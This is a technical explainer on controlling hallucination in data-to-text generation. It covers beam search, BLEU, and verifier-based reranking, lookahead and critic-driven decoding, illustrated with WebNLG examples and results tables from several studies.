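# Controlling hallucination while generating text from structured facts: the trade-off between faithfulness and output quality

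## The task, beam search and the two demands on the output

Knowledge-to-text generation, also called data-to-text or graph-to-text generation, is the task of producing a text that states a given set of structured facts. The facts usually come from a machine-readable database of encyclopedic knowledge, such as Wikidata or DBpedia, and a system might turn them into an encyclopedia entry or an answer in a dialogue. For several years the standard tool has been a neural language model, a program that writes text word by word. Researchers adapt it to the task by training it further on pairs of facts and texts, which is called fine-tuning. These models write fluently, but some of their sentences contain hallucinations, which are claims that contradict the input facts or that the facts do not support.

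One remedy leaves the language model (the generator) unchanged and adds a second model, the verifier, which scores how well the input facts support a candidate text. The best-documented method of this kind is TWEAK, which Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Think While You Write*. TWEAK improves faithfulness by their measure, but it usually makes the output less similar to texts that people wrote for the same facts.

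### Facts in, text out

The input is a list of triples, each of the form subject, relation, object. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *The WebNLG Challenge*, give an example with these three facts:

- (John E Blaha, occupation, fighter pilot)
- (John E Blaha, place of birth, San Antonio)
- (John E Blaha, date of birth, 26 August 1942)

The outputs below are made up to show what can go right and wrong with these three facts.

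| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942, was a fighter pilot. | Faithful and complete |
| John E Blaha, born in Houston on 26 August 1942, was a fighter pilot. | Contradiction |
| John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942, was a fighter pilot and flew on the Space Shuttle. | Unsupported addition |
| John E Blaha, born in San Antonio, was a fighter pilot. | Omission of the birth date |

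Qiu and colleagues place two demands on an output. A high-quality text describes all the input facts in a grammatical and readable way. A faithful text adds no claims to those facts and contradicts none of them. Omitting a fact therefore lowers quality but not faithfulness. For example, the last sentence in the table is faithful, and so is "John E Blaha was a fighter pilot", which leaves out two of the three facts. A system could become more faithful by writing less, which is one reason to measure both.

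Real systems make all of these errors. Qiu and colleagues gave one generator the fact that Carnival Corporation & plc is the parent company of the cruise line Costa Crociere, and it produced a sentence that reversed the ownership. Given a battlefield whose nearest city is Frederick, Maryland, the same generator put the two names side by side without stating the relation between them. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2024) adds a category called distortion for names and values that come out partly wrong, as when the Turkish scholar Nurhan Atasoy becomes "Guran Ataturk".

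The mix of errors depends on the generator. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) manually checked the outputs of two systems on the same 110 inputs: T5-large, a fine-tuned model from 2019, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large recent model given only instructions and a few examples. Ten T5-large outputs contained contradictions or corrupted names, and 11 left out at least one triple. Nemotron's outputs had no contradictions and one omission, but nine contained plausible additions that the triples did not support, compared with three for T5-large. The samples are small, but they suggest that newer models have changed the typical kind of error more than they have eliminated errors.

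### Faithful is not the same as true

The Space Shuttle sentence in the table is true, since Blaha did fly on the Shuttle, but it is still a hallucination because no input triple supports it. Qiu and colleagues make the same distinction in their training data. For the triple (Ireland, largest city, Dublin), they label a sentence calling Dublin the national capital as unsupported, although it is correct.

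Faithfulness to the input and factual truth differ most visibly when the input itself is false. Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, gave fine-tuned models deliberately corrupted facts, such as that the United States is part of California. A version of T5 trained on properly ordered triples faithfully reproduced that falsehood, while a version trained on shuffled triples corrected it. When the false input had the United States as part of Amarillo, Texas, both versions wrote the true statement instead. A generator that corrects false facts from memory hides errors in the database, and it could also overwrite a correct fact that is unusual or new.

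Allowing some true additions makes sense in other tasks. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) suggests that correct outside information may improve a summary, but *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of the outside material in machine-written news summaries was wrong. The case for allowing additions is even weaker in knowledge-to-text generation, because the purpose is to express the given facts.

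### How a search turns probabilities into a text

A generator does not produce a finished sentence in one go. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the triples *x* and the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) The probability of a whole text *y* is the product of these numbers. Programs add logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking:

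$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Every log-probability is zero or negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable text. Nobody can score every possible text, so a decoding procedure explores a few. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step and never revises that choice. Beam search keeps a fixed number *k* of partial texts, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, ranks the extensions by total log-probability and keeps the best *k*. With *k* = 1, it is the same as greedy search. Qiu and colleagues used beams of three to five in their main experiments.

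Suppose the input is the single triple (Ireland, largest city, Dublin), the text so far is "Dublin is Ireland's", and the beam size is 2. The probabilities here are invented. For the next word the generator gives "largest" 0.45, "capital" 0.40 and "biggest" 0.10. Beam search keeps "largest" (log-probability −0.80) and "capital" (−0.92) and drops "biggest". In the second step, "city" has probability 0.60 after "largest" and 0.80 after "capital". The four best extensions are these:

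| Continuation of "Dublin is Ireland's" | Sum | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital city | −0.92 − 0.22 | −1.14 | 0.32 |
| largest city | −0.80 − 0.51 | −1.31 | 0.27 |
| largest urban | −0.80 − 1.61 | −2.41 | 0.09 |
| capital and | −0.92 − 2.30 | −3.22 | 0.04 |

Beam search keeps the top two candidates, and the unsupported one now leads. If the sentence ends there, the output is "Dublin is Ireland's capital city". Greedy search would have produced the faithful sentence because it would have committed to "largest" one step earlier. On WebNLG, the main benchmark for the task, Qiu and colleagues found that beam search beat greedy search on both faithfulness and quality, so this example should not count against beam search in general. The example illustrates that the score has no term for whether the triple supports the sentence. The triple affects the result only through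 the generator's probabilities, and if those favour a false word, a more thorough search will find it more reliably.

One reason a model may add facts that are not in its input is that it has learned patterns from its training texts. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, trained T5-large on Wikipedia sentences, which tend to give a person's birth date, death date and occupation together. When the input held only the two dates for Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, the model added an occupation and called him "an Albanian actor", because a sentence without an occupation would have been less typical and so less probable.

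Generators also rely on remembered facts and use the input's structure only loosely. Ribeiro and colleagues shuffled the parts of the triples so that the input no longer showed how the entities were related. On WebNLG, a small T5 model's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human-written texts, fell only from 63.41 to 61.54. A model that scores almost as well without this structure offers little protection against swapping a parent company and its subsidiary.

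Errors also compound because each new word depends on the words before it. After "an Albanian", the model continues a sentence about an Albanian. Qiu and colleagues connect this with exposure bias, the problem that a model trained on correct texts has to continue from its own mistakes.

Changing the search rule alone seems to do little to reduce omissions. Faille and colleagues ran BART, another fine-tuned generator, on 1,779 WebNLG inputs with greedy search, beam search and two methods that pick randomly among the more probable words. A rather noisy automatic detector found omissions in 844 texts from greedy search and in 974 to 985 from each of the others. In a hand-checked sample, the overlap between the entities that any two methods left out averaged 0.53 to 0.63, where 1 means identical sets. Faille and colleagues trace much of the problem to the encoder, the part of the model that reads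 the input. But all four methods choose words by the generator's own probabilities, so the experiment did not test search that uses outside information.

### BLEU and the other scores

The usual measure of quality is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) devised for machine translation. It counts the n-grams (sequences of *n* words) that the output shares with one or more references, which are human-written or collected texts for the same input. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A clipping rule keeps repetition from inflating the score by crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. For the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat", the rule lowers *p*₁ from 7/7 to 2/7.

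Precision alone would also reward an output of two safe words, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty BP. With *c* the total length of the outputs and *r* the total length of the closest-matching references,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

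The result lies between 0 and 1, and most papers multiply it by 100.

If the reference is "Dublin is Ireland's largest city", the unfaithful output "Dublin is Ireland's capital city" matches it on four of five single words, two of four pairs, one of three triplets and neither of the two four-word sequences. The faithful rewording "The largest city in Ireland is Dublin" matches on only four of seven words and one of six pairs. Because a single zero makes the product of the precisions zero, BLEU adds up the counts over an entire test set before computing them. Scores also depend on the number of references. Papineni and colleagues report that one human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. BLEU scores from different test set-ups are therefore not comparable.

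Four other terms recur in the experiments:

- METEOR also matches words with the references, but it accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word.
- BERTScore compares the output with a reference through numerical representations that a language model computes for each word in its context, so different words of similar meaning can match.
- FactKB is a learned score that needs no reference. Its makers trained a language model on factual knowledge, and Qiu and colleagues use it as their measure of faithfulness, though it is a proxy and not a count of errors.
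- Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. An NLI model can serve as a verifier if the input facts take the place of the first text and the generated sentence that of the second.

### Datasets and generators

TWEAK's experiments use three datasets, of which WebNLG is the cleanest. Gardent and colleagues drew 9,674 distinct sets of triples from 15 DBpedia categories, such as astronauts, airports and food. Crowd workers wrote the texts, producing 25,298 pairs of triples and text. *Stage-wise Fine-tuning for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2021) gives the usual split of 18,102 pairs for training, 2,268 for validation and 4,928 for testing. Five of the categories occur only in the test set.

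Agarwal and colleagues built TekGen by automatically matching Wikidata triples with sentences from the opening section of the subject's Wikipedia page. A triple matches a sentence if the sentence mentions its object; the procedure does not check the relation. Jin, Guo and colleagues (2020) built GenWiki from Wikipedia passages and DBpedia triples on the same topics, without pairing them one to one, and had annotators align 1,000 pairs by hand as a test set. Automatic matching can pair triples with sentences containing details that no triple contains, so some references are unfaithful.

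| Dataset | Source of triples | Texts | Size | Triples per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | DBpedia | Written for the triples | 25,298 pairs | 1 to 7 |
| TekGen | Wikidata | Wikipedia sentences, matched automatically | About 8 million pairs | About 2 or more on average |
| GenWiki | DBpedia | Wikipedia passages, unpaired in training | 1.3 million texts and as many graphs | 1 to 10, average about 2 |

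Qiu and colleagues trained one of their verifiers on data derived from WebNLG, so TekGen and GenWiki test it out of distribution, on a different kind of data from its training data. The number of triples in the input also matters. Priyanka and colleagues had a language model judge T5-large's WebNLG outputs, and the share judged to be missing a triple rose from 3% for inputs of one or two triples to 27% for inputs of four or more.

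The generators are BART and T5, both released in October 2019. BART was trained to reconstruct text that had been corrupted (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019). T5 treats every task as turning one text into another (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019), and its initial training consisted of filling in missing stretches of web text (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). Following Ribeiro and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues wrote the triples as one string, with a marker before each subject, relation and object, and fine-tuned the large versions of both models, which have 406 million (BART) and 770 million (T5) parameters. These are small, old models by the standards of late 2026. In the comparison by Priyanka and colleagues, two judge models found a faithfulness error in 12% to 18% of T5-large's WebNLG outputs and in 2% to 10% of those from four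 recent prompted models. TWEAK's gains with T5-large were therefore measured on a generator that had more errors to remove than these recent models.

### Where a verifier can act

In the Dublin example, the faithful sentence was still in the beam after the second step, ranked just below the false one. A verifier that scored the two finished sentences could rank the faithful one first. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar when they scored each finished sentence against its triples and discarded the worst 1%. Checking finished texts takes little compute, and the verifier has whole sentences to judge. But it can only choose among the candidates that survive the search. If one more false continuation had scored above −1.31, the faithful sentence would have dropped out of the beam of two before the verifier could score it.

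A verifier can instead intervene at each word, lowering the score of "capital" before it enters the text. But it then has to judge fragments such as "Dublin is Ireland's", which neither agrees nor conflicts with the triple. Qiu and colleagues observe that NLI models, which are trained on complete statements, tend to give unfinished sentences low entailment scores whether or not they contain an error.

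TWEAK scores the partial candidates in the beam and also looks ahead. For each candidate, the generator quickly writes a provisional continuation to the end, and the verifier can score that continuation as well as the words already in place. A candidate that contains no false claim yet but is likely to lead to one can then drop in rank before the claim appears. This takes more computation, because the generator has to write a continuation for every candidate at every step.

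## Reranking finished candidates with a faithfulness classifier

The simplest way to use a verifier is reranking: beam search runs to the end, and the program then chooses again among the finished texts by combining the verifier's score with the generator's. If *B* is the set of finished candidates and *s* is the verifier's score, the rule is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in B} \left[\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \, s(x, y)\right]$$

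The number α is the faithfulness weight. At α = 0 the program returns the same text as ordinary beam search. At a very large α it picks the candidate with the best verifier score and uses the generator's score only to break ties.

### Counting missing and wrong facts

In a narrow domain the verifier can be a set of hand-written rules. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, tested such rules on E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions. Each input is a list of slots, which are attributes with a value, such as an area with the value "riverside". The slot error rate (SER) compares a text with its input:

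$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong values}}{\text{number of slots}}$$

One input uses seven slots to describe a coffee shop called Cotto. A crowd worker's text for it left out the price range and put the shop in the city centre instead of by the river, so its slot error rate is 2/7, or 29%. Up to 40% of the texts in the original dataset omit or add information, so Dušek and colleagues also trained their generator, TGen, on a cleaned version in which they had corrected the inputs to match the texts.

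TGen returns the finished candidate with the lowest estimated slot error rate. The estimate came from either a trained classifier or rules that match wording to slot values. Results on the original test set are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Reranker | Slot error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 15.94% | 63.37 |
| Original | Trained classifier | 4.27% | 66.41 |
| Original | Rules | 1.80% | 67.06 |
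| Cleaned | None | 0.97% | 65.87 |
| Cleaned | Trained classifier | 0.12% | 66.24 |
| Cleaned | Rules | 0.03% | 65.97 |

With the original training data, reranking improved both accuracy and BLEU. Almost all the errors were omissions (15.77 of the 15.94 points), and a candidate that restores a missing fact shares more words with the references. Unsupported additions made up only 0.06 points without a reranker and 0.14 with the trained one. The gains were therefore in completeness, which is part of quality, and had little to do with faithfulness. Cleaning the training data removed more errors than the trained reranker did.

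The same rule-based script reranked the candidates and measured the slot error rate. The 1.80% that remained after reranking therefore counts the errors that no candidate avoided, and no other reranker could get a lower rate from those beams.

Rules need rewriting for every new domain. In *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, Juraska and Walker (2021) avoided them by using the generator's cross-attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. A very high weight on an input word in the first layer suggests that the generator has just copied it. Moderate weights in the lower half of the layers suggest a paraphrase. If a slot still has a noticeable weight when the generator is about to end the text, the generator has probably left it out. Their program counts the errors it infers in each of ten finished candidates, picks the one with the fewest, and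 breaks ties by log-probability.

On ViGGO, a dataset of dialogue about video games, the attention method reduced the slot error rate of a small T5 model from 0.95% to 0.49%, while BLEU went from 54.0 to 54.1. A rule-based reranker that had taken dozens of hours to write reached 0.24%. On E2E, the attention method cut the same model's rate from 2.85% to 0.04%, and BLEU rose from 66.7 to 67.5. But Juraska and Walker say that the method cannot catch arbitrary hallucinations, because there is no reason to expect unrelated content to leave a recognisable trace in the attention to the input. The method would probably miss, for example, the claim that Blaha flew on the Space Shuttle.

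### DataTuner

A trained classifier can also detect unsupported additions, without rules for each domain. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020) describes DataTuner, a system that combines a fine-tuned GPT-2 generator with 345 million parameters and a classifier of about the same size, based on the language model RoBERTa. The classifier takes the input facts and a text together and gives the pair one of five labels.

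Nobody had labelled enough real errors to train the classifier, so Harkous and colleagues created errors by editing the texts in the generator's training data. The examples in this table are made up, but they follow the five editing methods.

| Label | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | John E Blaha was a fighter pilot. He was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942. |
| Omission | Delete the shortest sentence | He was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942. |
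| Repetition | Insert a copy of one sentence before another | He was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942. John E Blaha was a fighter pilot. He was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942. |
| Hallucination | Insert a sentence from another training text | John E Blaha was a fighter pilot. Dublin is Ireland's largest city. He was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942. |
| Value error | Replace a value with another from the same input | John E Blaha was a fighter pilot. He was born in fighter pilot on 26 August 1942. |

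The classifier learned these categories almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 97% to 98% on held-out examples of the same kind. Real errors can be subtler, because a generator may add a single word, such as a nationality, while the synthetic hallucination is a whole sentence about something else. The method for creating value errors would also never produce "born in Houston", because the replacement value always comes from the same input.

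It is hard to say how much this matters for DataTuner, but Goyal and Durrett (2020), *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, gives reason for caution. They trained a model to judge whether a source sentence supports each grammatical link in a generated sentence, such as the link between a verb and its subject. When the training errors came from swapping words of the same type, the model was right on 98.5% of new word-swap examples but on only 71.6% of examples from a real paraphrase generator, less than the 72.7% it would have scored by always answering "supported". Training on the generator's own poor outputs raised accuracy on the generator's examples to 88.4%.

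DataTuner runs a beam search of width five and applies the classifier to the complete candidates. A text scores 1 if the classifier labels it "accurate" and 0 if it gets any of the four error labels, and the generator's score breaks ties. The program therefore returns the generator's highest-ranked text among those labeled accurate, or its top-ranked text if all five fail.

Harkous and colleagues compared the same generator with and without the classifier on four datasets: WebNLG, ViGGO, a cleaned version of E2E, and LDC2017T10, whose inputs are graphs representing the meaning of sentences from news and blogs. Crowd workers rated 150 texts per dataset for fluency on a seven-point scale. They also judged whether each text conveyed everything in a human-written reference, without additions or repetition. This accuracy judgement is broader than faithfulness because it also penalises omissions.

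| Dataset | BLEU without → with | Judged accurate without → with | Fluency without → with | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 52.9 → 52.4 | 80.0% → 84.0% | 5.20 → 5.23 | 10.3% |
| LDC2017T10 | 37.2 → 37.7 | 77.3% → 78.0% | 4.87 → 4.79 | 11.3% |
| Cleaned E2E | 43.6 → 43.6 | 90.7% → 92.0% | 5.46 → 5.46 | 0.3% |
| ViGGO | 53.4 → 53.6 | 82.7% → 86.0% | 5.76 → 5.77 | 4.4% |

The last column follows from the classifier's own verdicts. On WebNLG the share of outputs that it labelled accurate rose from 81.4% to 91.7%, and an output changes only when a text that fails gives way to one that passes. (Those verdicts are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the classifier that chose the texts also graded them.)

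With the classifier, human raters judged slightly more texts accurate on all four datasets. The gain on WebNLG was four percentage points, or six texts out of 150, and the total over all four datasets rose from 496 to 510 out of 600. Harkous and colleagues tested their systems for significant differences from earlier systems and from human texts, but did not test the version with the classifier against the version without it. On Cleaned E2E, the classifier changed so few outputs that a sample of 150 should contain less than one changed text on average, yet the number of accurate texts rose by two. Some of that gain is probably luck or inconsistent rating. The WebNLG result is more believable because about 15 of the 150 texts should have changed.

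### Why the cost in quality is small

DataTuner in effect gives faithfulness an extremely large weight in the formula, because it always ranks a text that passes above one that fails, whatever their log-probabilities. Even so, BLEU fell by only half a point on WebNLG and did not fall on the other three datasets.

One reason is that the classifier chooses among only five texts, all of which the generator rated highly. They tend to be fluent and often differ in only a few words. At worst, the classifier returns the generator's fifth choice. Another reason is that the classifier's score is yes or no. A graded score would favour the text the classifier scored highest, even among several acceptable ones, whereas DataTuner picks the passing text that the generator ranked highest. Reranking also leaves the output unchanged on most inputs, so any loss on the changed outputs has less effect on the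 average.

A large weight on the verifier therefore harms output quality only when the verifier can steer the search towards texts that the generator would have ranked low, which reranking does not allow.

Harkous and colleagues also tried applying the classifier at every decoding step. They report, without giving figures, that this barely improved accuracy and took more computation as the text got longer. The classifier was poorly suited to this use because it was trained on complete texts and one of its error labels is omission, so it could reject almost any half-written text for leaving out facts still to come. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about stepwise verification with a model built for unfinished text.

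### The limits of the candidate pool

Choosing only among finished candidates protects quality but also limits the gain in faithfulness, since reranking cannot recover a text that the search has dropped. Rewriting avoids this limit. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini raised its precision from 0.640 to 0.881 by correcting its own text using a rule-based verifier. This requires a generator that can follow feedback, which a fine-tuned BART or T5 is not trained to do.

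Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, measured how much reranking could gain from an ordinary beam. They used BART-large to summarize news articles, so the source was a document instead of a set of triples. For each beam size, they compared the faithfulness score of the summary the model ranked first with the best score in the beam. The best score rose steadily as the beam grew, while the first-ranked summary's score improved much less.

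On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, one of their metrics was DAE, a later version of Goyal and Durrett's checker. It found an unsupported claim in 64.62% of the top summaries at beam size 2 and 63.49% at beam size 10. Always choosing the candidate that DAE rated best out of the ten would lower the share to 50.82%. Part of this difference is an artefact, since the maximum of ten noisy scores tends to exceed the maximum of two even if the texts are equally good, but the human ratings below confirm that some of it is real. A more recent name for the problem is the generation-verification gap, which *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes as a model generating correct answers that the selection method fails to pick consistently.

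### When the verifier chooses badly

Whether a reranker closes that gap depends on the verifier, and an ordinary NLI model may not be good enough. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, scored each summary *S* by how well the source document *D* entails its *n* sentences:

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

Here *N*(*d*, *s*ⱼ) is an NLI model's estimate of the probability that document sentence *d* entails summary sentence *s*ⱼ. Each summary sentence should have at least one document sentence that supports it.

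They first tested five NLI models on 107 news articles, each with five candidate summaries, including at least one correct and one incorrect. The generator's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with two of the NLI models raised this to 51.4% and 45.8%. Two others, including ESIM, lowered it slightly, to 39.3% and 38.3%. A fine-tuned BERT model did best, at 28.0%, which still left more than half of the errors, even though every article had a correct candidate. Accuracy on standard NLI tests did not predict how well a model reranked. A model with 73.7% accuracy on one such test reranked worse than a model with 70.3%.

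On a fresh test set, Falke and colleagues reranked all 100 candidates from each beam and had crowd workers check the newly chosen summaries for 100 articles. Incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, as reranking replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and did the reverse for 14. A difference of three summaries could easily be chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence of no gain than of harm. It used ESIM because the BERT model, the best of the five, was not available at the time. The larger pool may also have hurt, because with 100 candidates a faulty verifier has more chances to score an incorrect summary highly.

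In one example, an article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection just after his death. All five NLI models gave at least 96% probability to the incorrect summary sentence "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Nearly every word of it occurs in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspect that the models rely on such overlap. They also point out that the models were trained on texts quite unlike news. Both problems could affect knowledge-to-text generation. A sentence that swaps a parent company with its subsidiary still contains all the right names, and the input is a list of triples instead of ordinary prose.

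Wan and colleagues therefore reranked with metrics designed to detect unfaithful summaries, but a single metric was a poor guide. When they chose XSum summaries by FactCC, a classifier trained to spot factual inconsistencies, the FactCC score rose from 22.97 to 41.93. The share of summaries in which another metric, DAE, found errors barely changed, from 63.49% to 63.47%. Wan and colleagues also combined four metrics into one, using linear regression to fit the weights to human judgements of faithfulness. Reranking with this composite metric brought FactCC to 40.11 and cut the DAE error rate to 51.48%. Each result was nearly as good as choosing by that metric alone.

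Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* that comparing a summary only with its source is unreliable, so they also reward summaries that agree with others from the same generator. In their experiments, the effect of reranking on quality depended on the text it replaced. On the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, reranking by consistency with the source alone raised ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence shared with a reference, from 33.38 to 34.06 when the candidates were sampled at random. When they came from a diverse form of beam search, it lowered ROUGE-L from 31.64 to 30.67. A random sample is easier to improve on than the first text of a beam search, which has already been selected for its high probability under the generator. Rewarding agreement as well reduced the loss, giving a ROUGE-L of 31.23.

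### Looking ahead during the search

Wan and colleagues also tried to put better candidates into the beam in the first place. Like TWEAK, their method looks ahead. It scores each possible next word partly by a provisional text *ŷ*, which the generator completes greedily from that word:

$$f(y_t) = \log p(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) + w \cdot h(\hat{y}, x)$$

where *h* measures how well the source supports the provisional summary and *w* is the faithfulness weight. They used one of the four metrics for *h*, a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with its source, and applied it only to the five most probable words at each step. They set *w* to 25 for CNN/DailyMail and 55 for XSum after a search on validation data. Their criterion for that search included ROUGE-L and BERTScore against the references, so as not to optimise for faithfulness alone.

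Scoring is more effective when the unfinished summary is given a provisional ending. With greedy search on XSum, scoring only the words written so far reduced the DAE error rate from 65.35% to 64.06%, while scoring the completed text reduced it to 60.46%. *PrefixNLI* (2025) later tried to judge unfinished text directly by applying an entailment model at each step. Lookahead with beam search took about 3 seconds per summary, while reranking took 0.77 seconds.

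Human raters then judged 200 summaries from each system on each dataset for factual errors. Three annotators also picked the most and least informative of five summaries of the same article. A system's informativeness score is the percentage of times they picked its summary as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

| Dataset | Method | ROUGE-L | DAE error rate | Rated free of errors | Informativeness |
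|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Beam search | 37.11 | 63.49% | 43.5% | 1.8 |
| XSum | Reranking | 36.42 | 51.48% | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| XSum | Lookahead | 35.27 | 50.04% | 56.5% | 17.7 |
| XSum | Both | 34.71 | 41.04% | Not rated | Not rated |
| CNN/DailyMail | Beam search | 29.99 | 3.30% | 98.0% | 8.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Reranking | 30.08 | 1.92% | 98.5% | −2.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Lookahead | 28.66 | 1.68% | 98.5% | 31.0 |
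| CNN/DailyMail | Both | 28.86 | 1.08% | Not rated | Not rated |

The DAE figures are somewhat biased towards reranking, because DAE is part of the composite metric used to choose the texts. The human ratings do not have this bias, and on XSum they also show that both methods help and that lookahead helps more. Beam search made almost no errors on CNN/DailyMail, so there was little room for improvement.

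ROUGE-L fell as faithfulness rose in most rows, and lookahead scored about 1.3 to 1.8 points lower than beam search. Yet the annotators rated lookahead's summaries the most informative on both datasets. Wan and colleagues suggest that this happened because more than 70% of the reference summaries contain hallucinations, so a summary that omits such claims matches the references less well. ROUGE-L did match the annotators' ratings for random sampling, which had the lowest ROUGE-L and was also judged the least informative. The size of lookahead's lead in informativeness is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.32 for XSum and 0.22 for CNN/DailyMail, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

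## Checking each next word with a trained critic

Harkous and colleagues gained little by applying their reranking classifier at every decoding step, but that classifier had been trained only on complete texts. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, instead trained a classifier on unfinished texts and called it a critic. At each step, the critic estimates the probability that the text so far, including a proposed next word, matches the triples. The decoding program then lowers the scores of words for which this probability is low, without changing the generator.

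### The rule for one word

Let *c* be the event that the text matches the triples *x*. The generator supplies the probability of the next word *y*ₜ given the earlier words *y*₍<ₜ₎. The program needs the probability of that word given, in addition, that *c* holds, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\; p(c \mid y_{\le t}, x)}{p(c \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

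The denominator is the critic's verdict on the text before the new word. In greedy search all the possible next words continue the same text, so the denominator is the same for each of them and the program can ignore it. What remains is the generator's probability for the word, multiplied by the critic's probability for the text that ends in that word. Lango and Dušek work with logarithms and add a faithfulness weight λ:

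$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \log p(c \mid y_{\le t}, x)$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = 1. The formula closely follows one that Yang and Klein (2021) used in *FUDGE* to control things like the topic of a text or the formality of a translation. They warn that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant departs from Bayes' rule. Lango and Dušek set λ to 0.25 on WebNLG and to 1 on OpenDialKG, a dataset of conversations, so only the OpenDialKG setting follows the derivation exactly.

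The two methods also differ in what the classifier predicts. Yang and Klein train theirs to predict whether the finished text will have the desired property. The critic classifies only the text so far, and the method assumes that the rest will be correct, so the critic can't detect when a correct beginning is likely to lead to a false claim.

In this example of one greedy step, the triple is again (Ireland, largest city, Dublin), and the text so far is "Dublin is Ireland's". Unlike the generator in the earlier example, this one gives "capital" a slightly higher probability than the alternatives. All the numbers are invented, and λ is 0.25.

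| Next word | Generator's probability | Critic's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.73 − 0.58 = −1.31 |
| largest | 0.38 | 0.95 | −0.97 − 0.01 = −0.98 |
| biggest | 0.08 | 0.95 | −2.53 − 0.01 = −2.54 |
| main | 0.03 | 0.50 | −3.51 − 0.17 = −3.68 |
| second | 0.01 | 0.08 | −4.61 − 0.63 = −5.24 |

Without the critic, the program would write "capital"; with it, the program writes "largest". The weight λ determines how large a difference in the generator's probabilities the critic can overturn. The critic rates "largest" as 9.5 times as likely as "capital" to keep the text faithful, but a weight of 0.25 takes the fourth root of that ratio, about 1.8. If the generator had given "capital" more than 1.8 times the probability of "largest", the program would still have written the false word. At λ = 1, the generator would have had to give "capital" more than 9.5 times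 the probability of "largest" for that to happen.

The table has five rows because Lango and Dušek save time by running the critic only on the generator's five most probable words. The critic therefore cannot promote a faithful word that the generator ranks below fifth. This limit seems to matter little, since checking 15 words instead of five changed the results only slightly.

### Beam search and the missing term

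Ignoring the denominator is harmless only while all candidates share the same earlier words. In beam search they do not, so *p*(*c* | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *x*) differs from one beam to the next. If the program keeps the term, the sum over all the steps of a text with *n* words simplifies, because each verdict enters once with a plus sign and once, at the following step, with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \log p(c \mid y_{\le t}, x) - \log p(c \mid y_{<t}, x)\right] = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(c \mid y, x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

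The last term depends only on the triples, so it is the same for every candidate. The critic therefore contributes only a single judgement of the whole text so far. This is the reranking formula with a weight of 1, applied to partial texts. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, derived the result for beam search in general and observed that it keeps the classifier's errors from accumulating. They used it to control length and general quality, not faithfulness. With LLaMA-7B, a language model without instruction training, human raters preferred the guided output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search output 30.5%.

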